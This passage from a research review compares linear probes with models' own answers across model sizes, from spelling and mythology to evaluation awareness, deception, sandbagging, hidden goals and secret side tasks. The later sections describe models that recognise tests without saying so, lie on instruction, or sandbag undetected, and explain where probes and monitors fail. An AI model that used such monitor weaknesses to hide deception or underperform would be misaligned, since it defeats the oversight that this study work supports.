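The team then used only words with exactly two repeated letters and chose the queried letters evenly. The baseline fell to 0.40, and the probe exceeded it in 14 models. The gaps in the table come from the rebuilt versions of the two counting tasks and stay between 0.10 and 0.15 at both ends of the size range.

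On the letter-before task, the probe beat its baseline in only 8 of the 16 models. In the other eight, a classifier with no access to the model did at least as well as the probe, so any lead the probe has over the behavioural readout does not show that the model encodes an answer it fails to give. This makes the only growing lead in the study hard to interpret. If the probe fails mostly in small models, its lead may grow simply because it starts to work in larger ones.

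Even a probe that beats the baseline may be using a shortcut. The training set excluded the test words, but not the tokens in them. If several training words end in the token "ness", the probe can learn that this token goes with "s" and apply the rule to a new word. The word-only classifiers cannot do this because they have no information about letter order.

The team used a second set of probes to measure how much of the spelling is available in the token embedding, the vector that the model looks up for each token before the first layer. They placed each word in a sentence that contains no question (The word "cat" appears in this sentence.) and probed the word's own tokens. For the last letter, 73% of the accuracy above the baseline was already present in the embedding.

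The position of the probe can also change the trend. Accuracy grew reliably with model size at the end of the question but not at the word's own tokens. In Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy was higher at the word's tokens (0.307 above the baseline, against 0.257 at the end of the question), but in the 14B Phi-4 it was higher at the end of the question (0.434 against 0.344). With three solved examples, the difference between the two positions changed by about 0.10 for every tenfold increase in size. A probe on the word itself would therefore show a lead that narrows about that much faster than the one in the table.

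The output layer may account for some of the remaining gap. The team retrained the probe on only the part of the final activations that lies along directions in which the output layer's rows for the answer tokens differ. Accuracy fell by 0.016 in the third of cases with the smallest gaps and by 0.098 in the third with the largest. This would fit a model whose activations contain the letter in a form that the output layer does not use. However, Acharya and colleagues point out that the correlation does not show that the output layer causes the gap, because the reduced activations are part of the full ones.

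### Recognising a god's name and recalling it

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) found much larger gaps when it tested 18 open models, from 1.2B to 34B parameters, on mythology. It took 27 roles, such as the sun god or the household spirit, from a standard index of folk tales and identified the figure that fills each role in each of ten cultures, giving 270 names.

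The probe reads the activations at the name in a sentence like "Zeus embodies the role of the supreme sky god" and predicts which of ten cultures the name belongs to. Its accuracy at the best layer was between 61% and 88%, depending on the model. For the behavioural readout, the model has to write the name of the supreme sky god in Greek mythology when asked. Models did this correctly for 9% to 43% of the names, so the gaps between probe and behavioural readout were 26 to 70 percentage points.

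The probe predicts the culture from the name, while the model must produce the name from the culture. Someone who has never heard of Metsänhaltija may guess from the spelling that the name is Finnish, but could not produce it when asked for a Finnish forest spirit. A classifier that used only short letter sequences from the names identified the culture with 0.60 accuracy, and the probe for the smallest Gemma 4 model did not do significantly better.

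The team also ran a test much closer to the probe's task. The model gets the ten names that fill the same role in the ten cultures and has to pick the one from the culture in the question. Guessing scores 0.10, as it does for the probe. The next table compares the smallest and largest models in five families, and its last column converts the gap for written names to log-odds.

| Family | Probe | Picks the name | Writes the name | Probe minus picking | Probe minus writing | Probe minus writing, log-odds |
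|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1.2B to 8B | 0.79 → 0.88 | 0.20 → 0.74 | 0.09 → 0.25 | 0.59 → 0.14 | 0.70 → 0.63 | 3.64 → 3.09 |
| Phi-4, 3.8B to 14B | 0.83 → 0.86 | 0.52 → 0.86 | 0.20 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.00 | 0.63 → 0.55 | 2.97 → 2.62 |
| Gemma 4, 2B to 31B | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.41 → 0.95 | 0.27 → 0.43 | 0.20 → −0.26 | 0.34 → 0.26 | 1.44 → 1.08 |
| Yi 1.5, 6B to 34B | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.42 → 0.83 | 0.13 → 0.26 | 0.35 → 0.00 | 0.64 → 0.57 | 3.11 → 2.63 |
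| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 7B | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.40 → 0.67 | 0.12 → 0.24 | 0.35 → 0.13 | 0.63 → 0.56 | 3.09 → 2.54 |

For written names, the gap shrinks by 0.07 or 0.08 in every family and closes in none. Saturation does not explain this, because all of these scores are well below 1 and the log-odds shrink too. (The paper's own comparison within families gives a final gap of 0.33 for Gemma 4, which does not match the 0.26 in its main results. The gap shrinks either way.)

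When the model only has to pick the name, the gap closes completely in two of the five families and reverses in a third family. Seven of the 18 models picked names at least as accurately as the probe identified cultures. The gap in the small models is partly due to answer format. Llama-3.2-1B responded with an option letter only 4% of the time, so its score of 0.20 is weak evidence about what it encodes.

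Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models store the names but suppress them while generating text. The difference between picking and writing a name (0.67 against 0.26 on average) could have a simpler explanation: recognising a name is easier than recalling it. Two of their other results fit this explanation better. When a model got all five phrasings of a question wrong, its answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time, so no single wrong name was displacing the right one. They also applied the output layer to the activations of earlier layers, and in most models the correct name ranked first for fewer than a quarter of the entities at every layer. That method is unreliable in early layers, but it gives little evidence that the correct name appears in earlier layers and is then suppressed.

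Some of the questions may also have been unfair to written answers. The dataset gives Zeus as the correct Greek answer for "Thunder-god's weapon" and Deucalion, the man who survived the flood, for "Deluge/Great Flood". If the prompts used these descriptions, a model that named the thunderbolt would have been marked wrong. The team also notes that Odin, not Thor, was the chief Norse sky god, although their dataset gives Thor as the answer. A model choosing from ten options can still find the intended name because only one is Norse. Flaws like these lower the score for written answers at every model size, so some of the gap might remain however large the models became.

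The behavioural score also depended on the language of the question. Asking in both English and a language associated with the culture, and counting a name as recovered if either language worked, raised the share recovered by 0.08. This is as much as the reduction from the smallest to the largest model in any of the five families.

A better test would probe the activations at the end of the question. If the probe could identify the right name among several Finnish names when the model wrote something else, that would be evidence that the model encodes the name but does not express it.

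### Exam questions and sudden jumps in accuracy

Accuracy on some tasks jumps from one released model size to the next. If probes give early warning, they should find the information in models still too small to show the jump. One experimenter tested this with 37 models from eight open families, using 27 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The experimenter trained probes on every layer and summed each model's above-chance probe accuracy across layers.

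Where accuracy jumped sharply, the changes in activations clustered around the jump. Relative to network depth, the information became readable in earlier layers, while the layers where it was easiest to read moved deeper. Where accuracy rose smoothly, the total tracked accuracy less consistently, and the models did not develop the same broad signal in their late layers.

The information that probes could read therefore rose roughly together with the behaviour, which offers little support for a long lead. But 37 models in eight families means only four or five sizes per family, so a lead shorter than the gap between two sizes can be missed. If the probe would first succeed at 2B parameters and the output at 3B, but the family has no model between 1B and 4B, both will seem to appear at 4B.

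### What else changes with size

In the mythology study, model family matters more than size. The gap shrinks with size in both the Gemma 4 and Yi families, but for written names it is 0.34 in the 2B Gemma 4 model and 0.57 in the 34B Yi model. Comparing only these two models would suggest that the gap grows with size. Families differ in training data, tokenizers and architecture, and the largest models in a comparison often come from different families than the smallest.

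Acharya and colleagues partly deal with this by also calculating trends within families for the strength of the probe's signal. For the gaps, they report the ten models without post-training separately. The other six, the study's Qwen3 and Phi-4 models, had higher forced-choice accuracy (0.62 against 0.52) even though they are slightly smaller on average, so size does not explain the difference. But since every Qwen3 and Phi-4 model had been post-trained, the study cannot separate the effect of post-training from that of family.

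Trends can differ even when every comparison stays within a family. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, trained probes to estimate a model's error in predicting the next token of ordinary text. On average across 13 models, the highest output probability and the length of the activation vector accounted for 58% of the probe's correlation with the error. Carmichael then also controlled for whatever a small neural network could predict from the final activations. The next table gives the correlation that remained after all three output-side controls.

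| Family | Remaining correlation, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.099 (124M), rising to 0.174 (1.5B) |
| Llama 3 | 0.120 (1.2B), 0.031 (3B), −0.002 (8B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.059 (0.5B), 0.127 (1.5B), 0.144 (3B), 0.137 (7B), 0.096 (14B) |
| Pythia | 0.147 (70M), 0.169 (160M), 0.043 (410M), 0.120 (1B), 0.003 (1.4B), 0.088 (2.8B), 0.110 (6.9B), 0.097 (12B) |

The probe's advantage grows with size in GPT-2, vanishes in Llama 3, and rises and then falls in Qwen2.5. In Pythia, it nearly disappears at 410M and 1.4B but not at 1B. A consistent trend in one family is therefore weak evidence about another. The label is unusual because it concerns the model's errors in predicting text rather than a fact or an answer, so these trends may not carry over to spelling or logic.

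Carmichael attributes the two low points in Pythia to architecture, because the 410M and 1.4B models are the only sizes with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer. A second version of the 1.4B model, trained on deduplicated text, gave the same result. The explanation is plausible but rests on two sizes, and its p-value of 0.036 is valid only if Carmichael chose the configuration before seeing the results.

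The result also depends on when in training the model is tested, and a released model is only one checkpoint. Before the output-side network was taken into account, the 1.4B model's signal was strong early in training, weak at step 16,000, strong again at step 64,000 and weak at the end.

Post-training can produce a trend with model size that the base models don't show. In the base versions of Qwen2.5, the probe's correlation after controlling for output confidence and vector length was 0.215 at 0.5B and 0.214 at 14B. In the instruction-tuned versions, it fell from 0.312 to 0.237 between the same two sizes.

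Finally, the probe learns the task from far more data than the model does. In the spelling study, each probe trains on about 530 labelled examples, whereas the model is given three. Part of the gap may only reflect how much easier it is to learn what the question requires from 530 examples, and a small model probably needs that help more. Acharya and colleagues therefore warn against reading the gap as a measure of unused ability. Using the same labelled words to fit a correction to the model's 26 letter scores would make the comparison fairer, much as a fitted threshold repaired Qwen3-0.6B's YES and NO answers.

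Giving every probe the same number of examples also biases comparisons between model sizes, because probes on larger models usually have more weights to fit. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, Carmichael needed between 400,000 and 540,000 training tokens before the probe's faint signal reached full strength. With less data, repeated runs gave similar values that were too low, so the small spread did not reveal the problem.

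The mythology probes had only about 216 training names each. Adding the last quarter of those names still raised probe accuracy by 0.06 to 0.08 in the four Gemma 4 models. This helps explain why the 31B model picked the right name 95% of the time while its probe identified the culture only 69% of the time. When a probe's lead shrinks as models grow, part of the reason may be that the probe has too little training data to capture what the larger model knows.

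Software bugs can also look like differences between model families. In an early run of the spelling study, the code looked for Gemma-2's answer at the wrong token because its tokenizer pads short prompts on the left instead of the right. Gemma-2-9B scored 0.098 on naming the first letter of a word in that run, but 1.000 when it generated its answers one prompt at a time.

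## Evaluation awareness and deception in larger models

For spelling, logic and mythology, the experimenter knows the right answer and can see when the model gets it wrong. A probe is more useful as an alarm for things a model may never write, such as that it recognises a test or intends to mislead. Experiments on these cover larger models, up to 397B parameters, but their labels are less certain, and a probe can succeed just by detecting the wording that determines the label.

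### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, its results overstate how safe it is in ordinary use. Developers usually look for evaluation awareness by having a second model search the first model's written reasoning for explicit remarks about tests.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, explain how reading a model's written reasoning can miss evaluation awareness. They cite UK AI Security Institute figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When the institute asked the models after an interaction whether it had been a test, the detection rate was 12.5% for Opus 4.5 and 45.5% for Opus 4.6. But the rate at which the models raised the subject themselves fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone relying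 on the written reasoning would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests far less often. This kind of behavioural readout can therefore weaken from one release to the next even as models get better at recognising tests.

Asking the model directly has a different weakness, because it shows what the model can work out when prompted but not whether it noticed the test while doing the task. To get a label for each prompt, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on fictional documents about models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are in a test. Further training removed most remarks about tests from the model's reasoning, but the model still added the sign.

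When the system prompt identified it as one of these models, the trained model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on the exam benchmark MMLU but only 5.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When the system prompt also described the interaction as an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. The sign therefore depends on whether the model classifies the interaction as a test, which may differ from the experimenter's classification.

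The team then applied ten linear probes to activations from before the sign appeared, and none predicted it reliably. They had fitted the probes on the original model, so some of the failure could come from changes during the extra training. Even so, the result suggests that a probe trained on prompts labelled by source may tell benchmark questions from ordinary requests without detecting whether the model has recognised a test.

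### Probe and answer scores in 11 models

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) compares probes with written answers at several model sizes. The 400 test prompts come from the Situational Awareness Dataset and are labelled by source, half from evaluations and half from deployment (ordinary use). For the behavioural readout, the model classifies each prompt with one word, "evaluation" or "deployment".

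Manek builds the probe from a separate set of 203 pairs, which contain questions such as whether the model is aware of being evaluated, with the answers A and B. The probe's direction at each layer is the difference between the average activation at the answer token for the "evaluation" answers and the average for the "deployment" answers. A test prompt's score is the average projection of its tokens onto that direction.

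The next table gives the results. Relative depth is the index of the probe's best layer divided by the total number of layers, so 0 is the start of the network and 1 is the end.

| Model | Probe, AUROC | Relative depth of best layer | Written answer, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
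| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.515 |

The probe scores higher than the written answer in every one of the 11 models except the 2B Gemma model, where the answer scores 0.770 and the probe 0.756. At face value, the probe's lead falls from 0.32 to 0.14 between the 3B and 32B Qwen models. In Gemma it rises from −0.01 to 0.08, because both scores fall with size and the answer's score falls faster.

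These differences only roughly measure the probes' lead, because they subtract an accuracy from an AUROC. An accuracy near 0.5 could also hide a one-sided preference, like Qwen3-0.6B's for YES, which the logit margin between the two words would reveal. The 1B Llama model has the largest difference, but it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts, and Manek calculates its accuracy from those alone.

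The probe scores are probably somewhat inflated, because Manek chose each model's best layer using the test prompts. With 400 prompts, even a single layer's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.025. Qwen's drop from 0.792 at 3B to 0.690 at 7B is larger than this noise would normally produce, but the differences among the 7B, 14B and 32B models are not.

### The challenge to a power law

Manek's results conflict with those of Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), who report in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that evaluation awareness rises with model size as a power law, from 0.27B to 70B parameters across four families. Under a power law, multiplying model size by a fixed factor always multiplies awareness by another fixed factor. They measure awareness as the distance of the best probe's AUROC from 0.5, in either direction. They did not compare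 the probes with the models' answers, so even if the law holds, it does not show whether probes keep their lead over behavioural readouts.

The evidence for the law is thin. The paper gives a smoothed trend line but no exponent. It counts 15 models but names only ten outside the Qwen family: five Gemma 3, two Phi-3, two Llama 3.1 and one GPT-OSS. Of these families, only Gemma 3 has more than two sizes. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of the main analysis because its scores did not rise with size and its best layers were in unusual places. They said this might be because Qwen had seen evaluation data in training.

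Manek tested that explanation in two ways. When the models had to complete the last 40% of a test question, their text overlapped little with the original (0.11 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1), and Qwen did no better than the others. All 11 models also predicted the test prompts less accurately than comparable prompts. Simple memorisation is therefore unlikely, although the models may still have been trained on text about AI evaluations in general.

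Manek agrees with Chaudhary and colleagues about Qwen, the only model family both studies tested, so their main disagreement is whether to count it. Manek also tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 but not Gemma 3 or Llama 3.1, where Chaudhary and colleagues found rising scores, so those results could still be correct. But a law that holds in only some families can't be used to predict the probe's score in a new one.

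### When the best layer moves

In Manek's Qwen models, the best layer is near the end of the network at 1.5B and 3B and near the start at 14B and 32B. Manek tested no Qwen model between 7B and 14B, so the size at which the shift happens is unknown. In Gemma 2, the best layer also moves earlier, from 0.976 of the network's depth at 9B to 0.304 at 27B. In the two Llama models, which are close in size, it stays near the middle. Chaudhary and colleagues also found early peaks in Qwen2.5-32B, at layer 2, and in Gemma 3 27B, at layer 3. They used the same data and almost the same method, so their results confirm the measurement more than its interpretation.

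A shift like this can make a probe seem to lose its lead if an experimenter always places the probe at the same relative depth. The next table illustrates this with invented AUROCs for two models.

| | Probe at 95% depth | Probe at 3% depth | Logit margin | Lead at 95% depth | Lead at the better layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Large model | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

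The linear probes' lead over behavioural readouts almost vanishes as the model grows if the probes are trained at 95% depth, but it falls by only a quarter if the better layer is used for each model. The remedy is to choose each model's layer using data outside the test set, or to train one probe on several layers at once.

Manek suggests that large models may encode the test context more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is available from early layers. The position of the peak points to a simpler explanation. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.021 means layer 1, and the probe uses the activations that enter a layer. If the count starts at 1, as Manek specifies, no layer has acted yet. Each vector then depends only on its own token, and averaging the vectors over a prompt captures only which words it contains. The probe's direction would also have little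 to do with tests, because the answer token's vector would depend only on whether the answer was A or B. If the count starts at 0, only one layer has acted.

The early peaks may therefore reflect the vocabulary of the prompts. Evaluation prompts and ordinary requests probably use different words. A text-only baseline on the same 400 prompts would show how well those words alone separate the two groups. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the large models' probe scores are weak evidence of evaluation awareness, and the shift between layers could mean that the deeper signal fell below the word-level one.

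### Deception probes under changes of style

The probe's results also depend on the layer in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026). Kumar asked Gemma 3 models of 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B parameters 1,000 factual questions each under two system prompts, one telling the model to answer honestly and the other telling it to give false answers. A linear probe on the last token of the response then predicted which prompt the model had received.

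The probe was nearly perfect on held-out questions at every model size. Kumar then added instructions to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's, and applied the same probe without retraining it.

| Model | Probe's layer | No style instruction | Average over eight styles | Best style | Worst style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 8 of 26 | 0.999 | 0.652 | 0.820 (formal) | 0.499 (pirate) |
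| 4B | 33 of 34 | 0.998 | 0.759 | 0.865 (Shakespearean) | 0.542 (robotic) |
| 12B | 23 of 48 | 0.999 | 0.609 | 0.672 (pirate) | 0.566 (sarcastic) |
| 27B | 27 of 62 | 1.000 | 0.485 | 0.544 (pirate) | 0.429 (robotic) |

From 4B upwards, the probe gets worse with size, until at 27B it does no better than chance. Kumar attributes this to small differences in style that the two original prompts produce and the probe learns to rely on. A style instruction overrides those differences, and larger models follow such instructions more faithfully. This fits the decline from 4B to 27B, but it does not explain why the probe does worse at 1B than at 4B, since the 1B model follows style instructions least faithfully. The 4B probe is also the only one that uses a layer close to the output.

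To find out whether the decline was permanent, Kumar retrained the probe at 4B and 27B with added examples in four of the styles and tested it on the other four. The average AUROC was 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B. Because the probe did as well at 27B as at 4B, Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the decline and that the signal is not inherently hidden in larger models.

The conclusion is reasonable, but varied training data accounts for only a small part of the improvement at 27B. Kumar also reselected the layer for the retraining, moving from layer 27 to layer 34. The original kind of probe, trained only on neutral text, already scored 0.921 at layer 34. The next table compares average scores on the four styles left out of the retraining.

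| Probe | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral training data, original test | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Neutral training data, retraining experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Varied training data, retraining experiment | 0.979 | 0.983 |

At 27B, almost 90% of the recovery came before Kumar added the varied examples to the probe's training data. The examples may still have helped indirectly, because Kumar chose the new layer during the retraining experiment. The 4B score also rose, from 0.778 to 0.916, and Kumar explains the discrepancy only for 27B, so something besides the layer may have changed. But neither row of the retraining experiment shows the decline between 4B and 27B. An experimenter who kept the probe at layer 27 would have reported that deception becomes undetectable in large models.

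### Deception or the instruction to deceive

Kumar also warns that the probe may detect the deceptive prompt rather than the deception. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model answered correctly even though the system prompt told it to lie. The probe detected these examples just as easily as the real lies. At 4B, the AUROC was 0.998 for false answers and 0.999 for correct ones, and at 27B it was 1.000 and 0.998.

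If the probe detected false answers, it should have done worse on the correct ones. Kumar thinks the probe may detect an intention to deceive, which could persist when the model fails to lie, but more likely detects the effects of the prompt. Training the probe on several styles does not remove this doubt, because every deceptive example still comes with an instruction to deceive.

Probes trained on one kind of deception were poor at detecting other kinds at every model size. Kumar trained and tested probes on the factual questions, on role-play that involves deception, and on cases where the model's answer contradicts its own estimated belief. When the training and test sets differed, the AUROCs averaged 0.53 at 1B, 0.55 at 4B, 0.58 at 12B and 0.42 at 27B. A probe trained on role-play scored 0.854 on contradicted beliefs at 4B but 0.222 at 27B, where it ranked most pairs of cases in the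 wrong order. Kumar concludes that deception becomes more specific to its setting as models grow, but the averages drop only at 27B.

The study compares the probe with two kinds of information from the output side. The first is a classifier based on word counts, which had AUROCs of about 0.56 at 1B and 0.48 at 27B, so the probe's lead over it grew from 0.442 to 0.522. Part of that growth comes from the word classifier falling below chance; if its score at 27B were 0.5, the lead there would be 0.50. The second is entropy, calculated by applying the output layer to the activations at the probe's layer. Removing what entropy could explain lowered the probe's AUROC by at most 0.004. The probe therefore detects more than uncertainty about the next word, but neither comparison measures how well the model would report its own deception if asked.

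### A scaling law for probe error

Kumar's probes were nearly perfect on the original data even at 1B, so that data can't show whether they improve with size. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built harder datasets to test this. They found that a classifier based on single words and word pairs reached AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00 on 14 public safety datasets, which means that much of the label could be predicted from wording alone. Their own examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the true statement says that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and the false one says that he served in the Marine Corps.

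The six datasets cover truth, sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim), violations of a stated policy, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak surrounds a request with text that pushes the model to comply, and a prompt injection hides it in material that the model reads, such as an e-mail. Wu and Wei probed 20 base models from five families, with 0.5B to 72B parameters, and trained each probe on 32 to one million labelled examples. They measured the probe's error, which is 1 minus its AUROC. With plenty of labels, the error follows a power law:

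E(N) = A·N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the predicted error for a 1B model, and the exponent α sets how quickly the error falls with size. For a truth probe that reads every layer at every token in Qwen2.5, A is 0.147 and α is 0.216, so doubling the model size multiplies the predicted error by 2^(−0.216), or 0.86. The measured error fell from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B.

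The formula for a limited number of labels, D, adds one constant, B:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D·√N)

With no labels, the fraction at the end is 1 and the error is 0.5, which is chance. As D grows, the fraction approaches 0 and the error approaches E(N). The probe reaches half of this improvement when D equals B/√N, so a probe with a larger B needs more labels. For truth in Qwen2.5, B is 3,427. The next table gives the AUROCs that these constants predict.

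| Model size | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.556 | 0.722 | 0.828 |
| 8B | 0.684 | 0.862 | 0.906 |
| 72B | 0.815 | 0.924 | 0.941 |

The formula was off by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 at worst, so the entries for few labels are rough. They still show that the number of labels affects a comparison between model sizes, since the predicted difference between the smallest and largest models is 0.26 with 1,000 labels but 0.11 with a million. The mythology probes raised the concern that larger models need more training examples because their probes have more weights. In these experiments the opposite happened. The probe on the 0.5B model needed about 8,200 labels to cover half the distance to its lowest error, while the probe on the 72B model needed only 240.

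The exponent varies widely across the 30 combinations of task and family, each of which Wu and Wei fitted separately. For the probe that reads every layer, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, so doubling the model size could lower the error by anywhere from 3% to 35%. For a simpler linear probe on the last token, it ranged from 0.05 to 1.1. All the exponents are positive, so the probes improve with size in every combination. However, some fits use only two model sizes, and a power law can always fit two points exactly. In families with at least four sizes, the formulas predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

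The main results contain no comparison with the models' own answers or logit margins, so the law does not show whether the probe's lead shrinks. Suppose the output's error also follows a power law, C·N^(−β). The ratio of the output's error to the probe's is then

(C/A) · N^(α − β)

The output catches up as models grow if β is larger than α, and the probe pulls further ahead if α is larger. If both are 0.216, the ratio stays constant, but the raw difference in AUROC still falls by two thirds between 0.5B and 72B because of the ceiling effect. Fitting a scaling law to the output on the same examples would therefore do more to settle whether probes keep their lead than estimating the probe's law more precisely.

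While building the datasets, Wu and Wei looked for claims that even a small model can judge. They asked the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-0.5B about pairs of true and false statements and kept the 71,708 pairs on which it got both right. The truth dataset contains about 576,000 pairs. If the model judged all of them, it got both statements right in 12% of pairs, while random answers would do so in 25%. Such a low rate suggests a strong bias towards one answer. As with Qwen3-0.6B, some of a probe's apparent lead over this model's verdicts could come from a misplaced threshold.

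### Removing the text that reveals the behaviour

A probe can also gain an advantage from text that the behavioural monitor never receives. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* notes that researchers routinely remove system prompts and reasoning that reveal the behaviour when they evaluate output monitors. If the probe still has access to activations from that text, the comparison favours the probe even when it detects nothing beyond what the text states.

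The study tested sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Removing the revealing text lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting. The experimenters also trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, the AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 when the revealing text was available.

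For sandbagging, the probe did no better than chance when the model sandbagged without saying so, which is when a detector would be most useful. The comparison changes the model as well as the text, so the missing words may not explain the whole drop. But the probe also did worse after filtering alone, which suggests that the words explain some of it. This matches Kumar's finding that a probe can respond to an instruction whether or not the model follows it.

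Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes are false. In nearly all of the training data, the transcript or a well-known fact shows that the statement is false. They wanted to know whether the probes would also recognise lies that nothing in the text reveals.

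One test used two models trained to have different hidden goals. Both denied having a particular goal, but only one of them was lying. With their reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a monitor reading the text had no basis for telling the lies from the honest denials. The best probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on other data, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

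The lies and the honest denials came from different models, so the probe might have picked up an unrelated difference between the models. This is less likely given another test, in which the probes distinguished transcripts about a model's true hidden goal from transcripts about other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997. Earlier probes by Cooney and colleagues had failed in this setting, but the later success shows that this was not because the activations lacked the information.

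Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested agents given a secret side task alongside their ordinary work. On SHADE-Arena, a set of such scenarios, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor given only the agent's actions. On BashArena, a set of command-line tasks, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. These leads are small, although on SHADE-Arena the probe fell short of a perfect score by only a little over half as much as the monitor did.

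The text monitors saw neither the agent's system prompt nor its reasoning, while the instruction to pursue the side task could influence the activations. The scoring partly guarded against a probe that detected only this instruction, because it counted the agent's steps before starting the side task as negative cases. A probe that responded only to the instruction would have produced false alarms on those steps.

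Several differences in method could explain why these probes succeeded where those for sandbagging and bias failed. The strongest probes are small transformers that read six layers and many tokens, so their scores do not show what a linear probe could do. The probes were also trained on far more varied data than Kumar's. Perhaps most importantly, the experimenters added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". This turns an unstated action into an explicit true or false statement, which the probes had learned to judge. Sandbagging and bias need not involve any false statement unless someone asks about them.

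Probe detection improved in larger models, but text monitors may also do better if the larger models' actions are easier to interpret. Measuring the probes' lead would require comparing both monitors on the same text at every model size. The comparison would also need to include the model's own answer to the added question, scored by its logit margin, as a behavioural readout.

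## Warning before a failure appears in the text

An alarm has to flag the right response and do so in time. If a probe fires only after a failure has begun, anyone reading the text could see the problem too. De Negri and colleagues built PREWARN, a protocol for measuring when alarms come. They tested it on repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it runs out of tokens, in three open models of similar size: Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

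### How PREWARN scores an alarm

The team sampled ten responses from each model to 3,630 prompts on mathematics, code, medicine and other subjects, and cut every response off at 4,096 tokens. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then read each response that had hit the limit. It decided whether the response had fallen into a loop and quoted the passage where the loop began. Human reviewers checked these verdicts in the test data. They confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops, depending on the model, and kept the starting point in 74% to 92% of those. With these labels, the protocol has three steps:

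1. Mark the onset, which is the first token of the first loop.
2. Run the probe on healthy validation responses and choose the lowest threshold at which no more than a fixed share of them, such as 5%, set off an alarm. This share is the false-alarm budget.
3. Keep that threshold for the test responses, and compare the position of each first alarm with the onset.

The third step gives separate scores for catching a loop at all and for catching it before the onset. To encourage early alarms, the team trained the probes to treat the 256 tokens before the onset as part of the failure.

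The onset of a loop is strictly defined as the start of the first copy of the passage that later repeats, so the text contains no repetition at that point. If the passage is 100 tokens long, a reader sees nothing unusual until 100 tokens after the onset. Placing the onset at the first repeat would make every alarm look earlier.

### Similar models, different warnings

The next table shows results for linear probes on the unchanged models with a 5% budget. For comparison, random alarms flag each token with the same small probability, set to use up the same budget. Both early-warning columns count only loops that set off an alarm.

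| Model | Loops caught | Caught before the onset | Random alarms, before the onset | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 100% | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The probe for Mistral detects failures well but gives poor early warning. The team also trained small additional weights in the layers below each probe, which requires a second pass through those layers. At the best layer for each model, this moved the median alarm to 232 tokens before the onset for Apertus and 182 tokens before it for Llama, but the median alarm for Mistral still came 44 tokens after the onset.

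De Negri and colleagues suggest that Mistral's activations may contain little sign of a loop until it begins. Mistral's loops also start earlier, which leaves the probe less text to work with. The median loop starts near token 410 in Mistral, 820 in Apertus and 1,140 in Llama. These positions are calculated from the median delay of an alarm that fires only at the 4,096-token limit, which is 3,688 tokens after the onset for Mistral, 3,276 for Apertus and 2,958 for Llama.

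In Apertus and Llama, loops usually start after a healthy response would have ended. The probes also flag more tokens in long healthy responses, so part of their warning may be a reaction to length. An alarm that fires at a fixed length, calibrated to the same budget, would show how large that part is, but the study does not include one.

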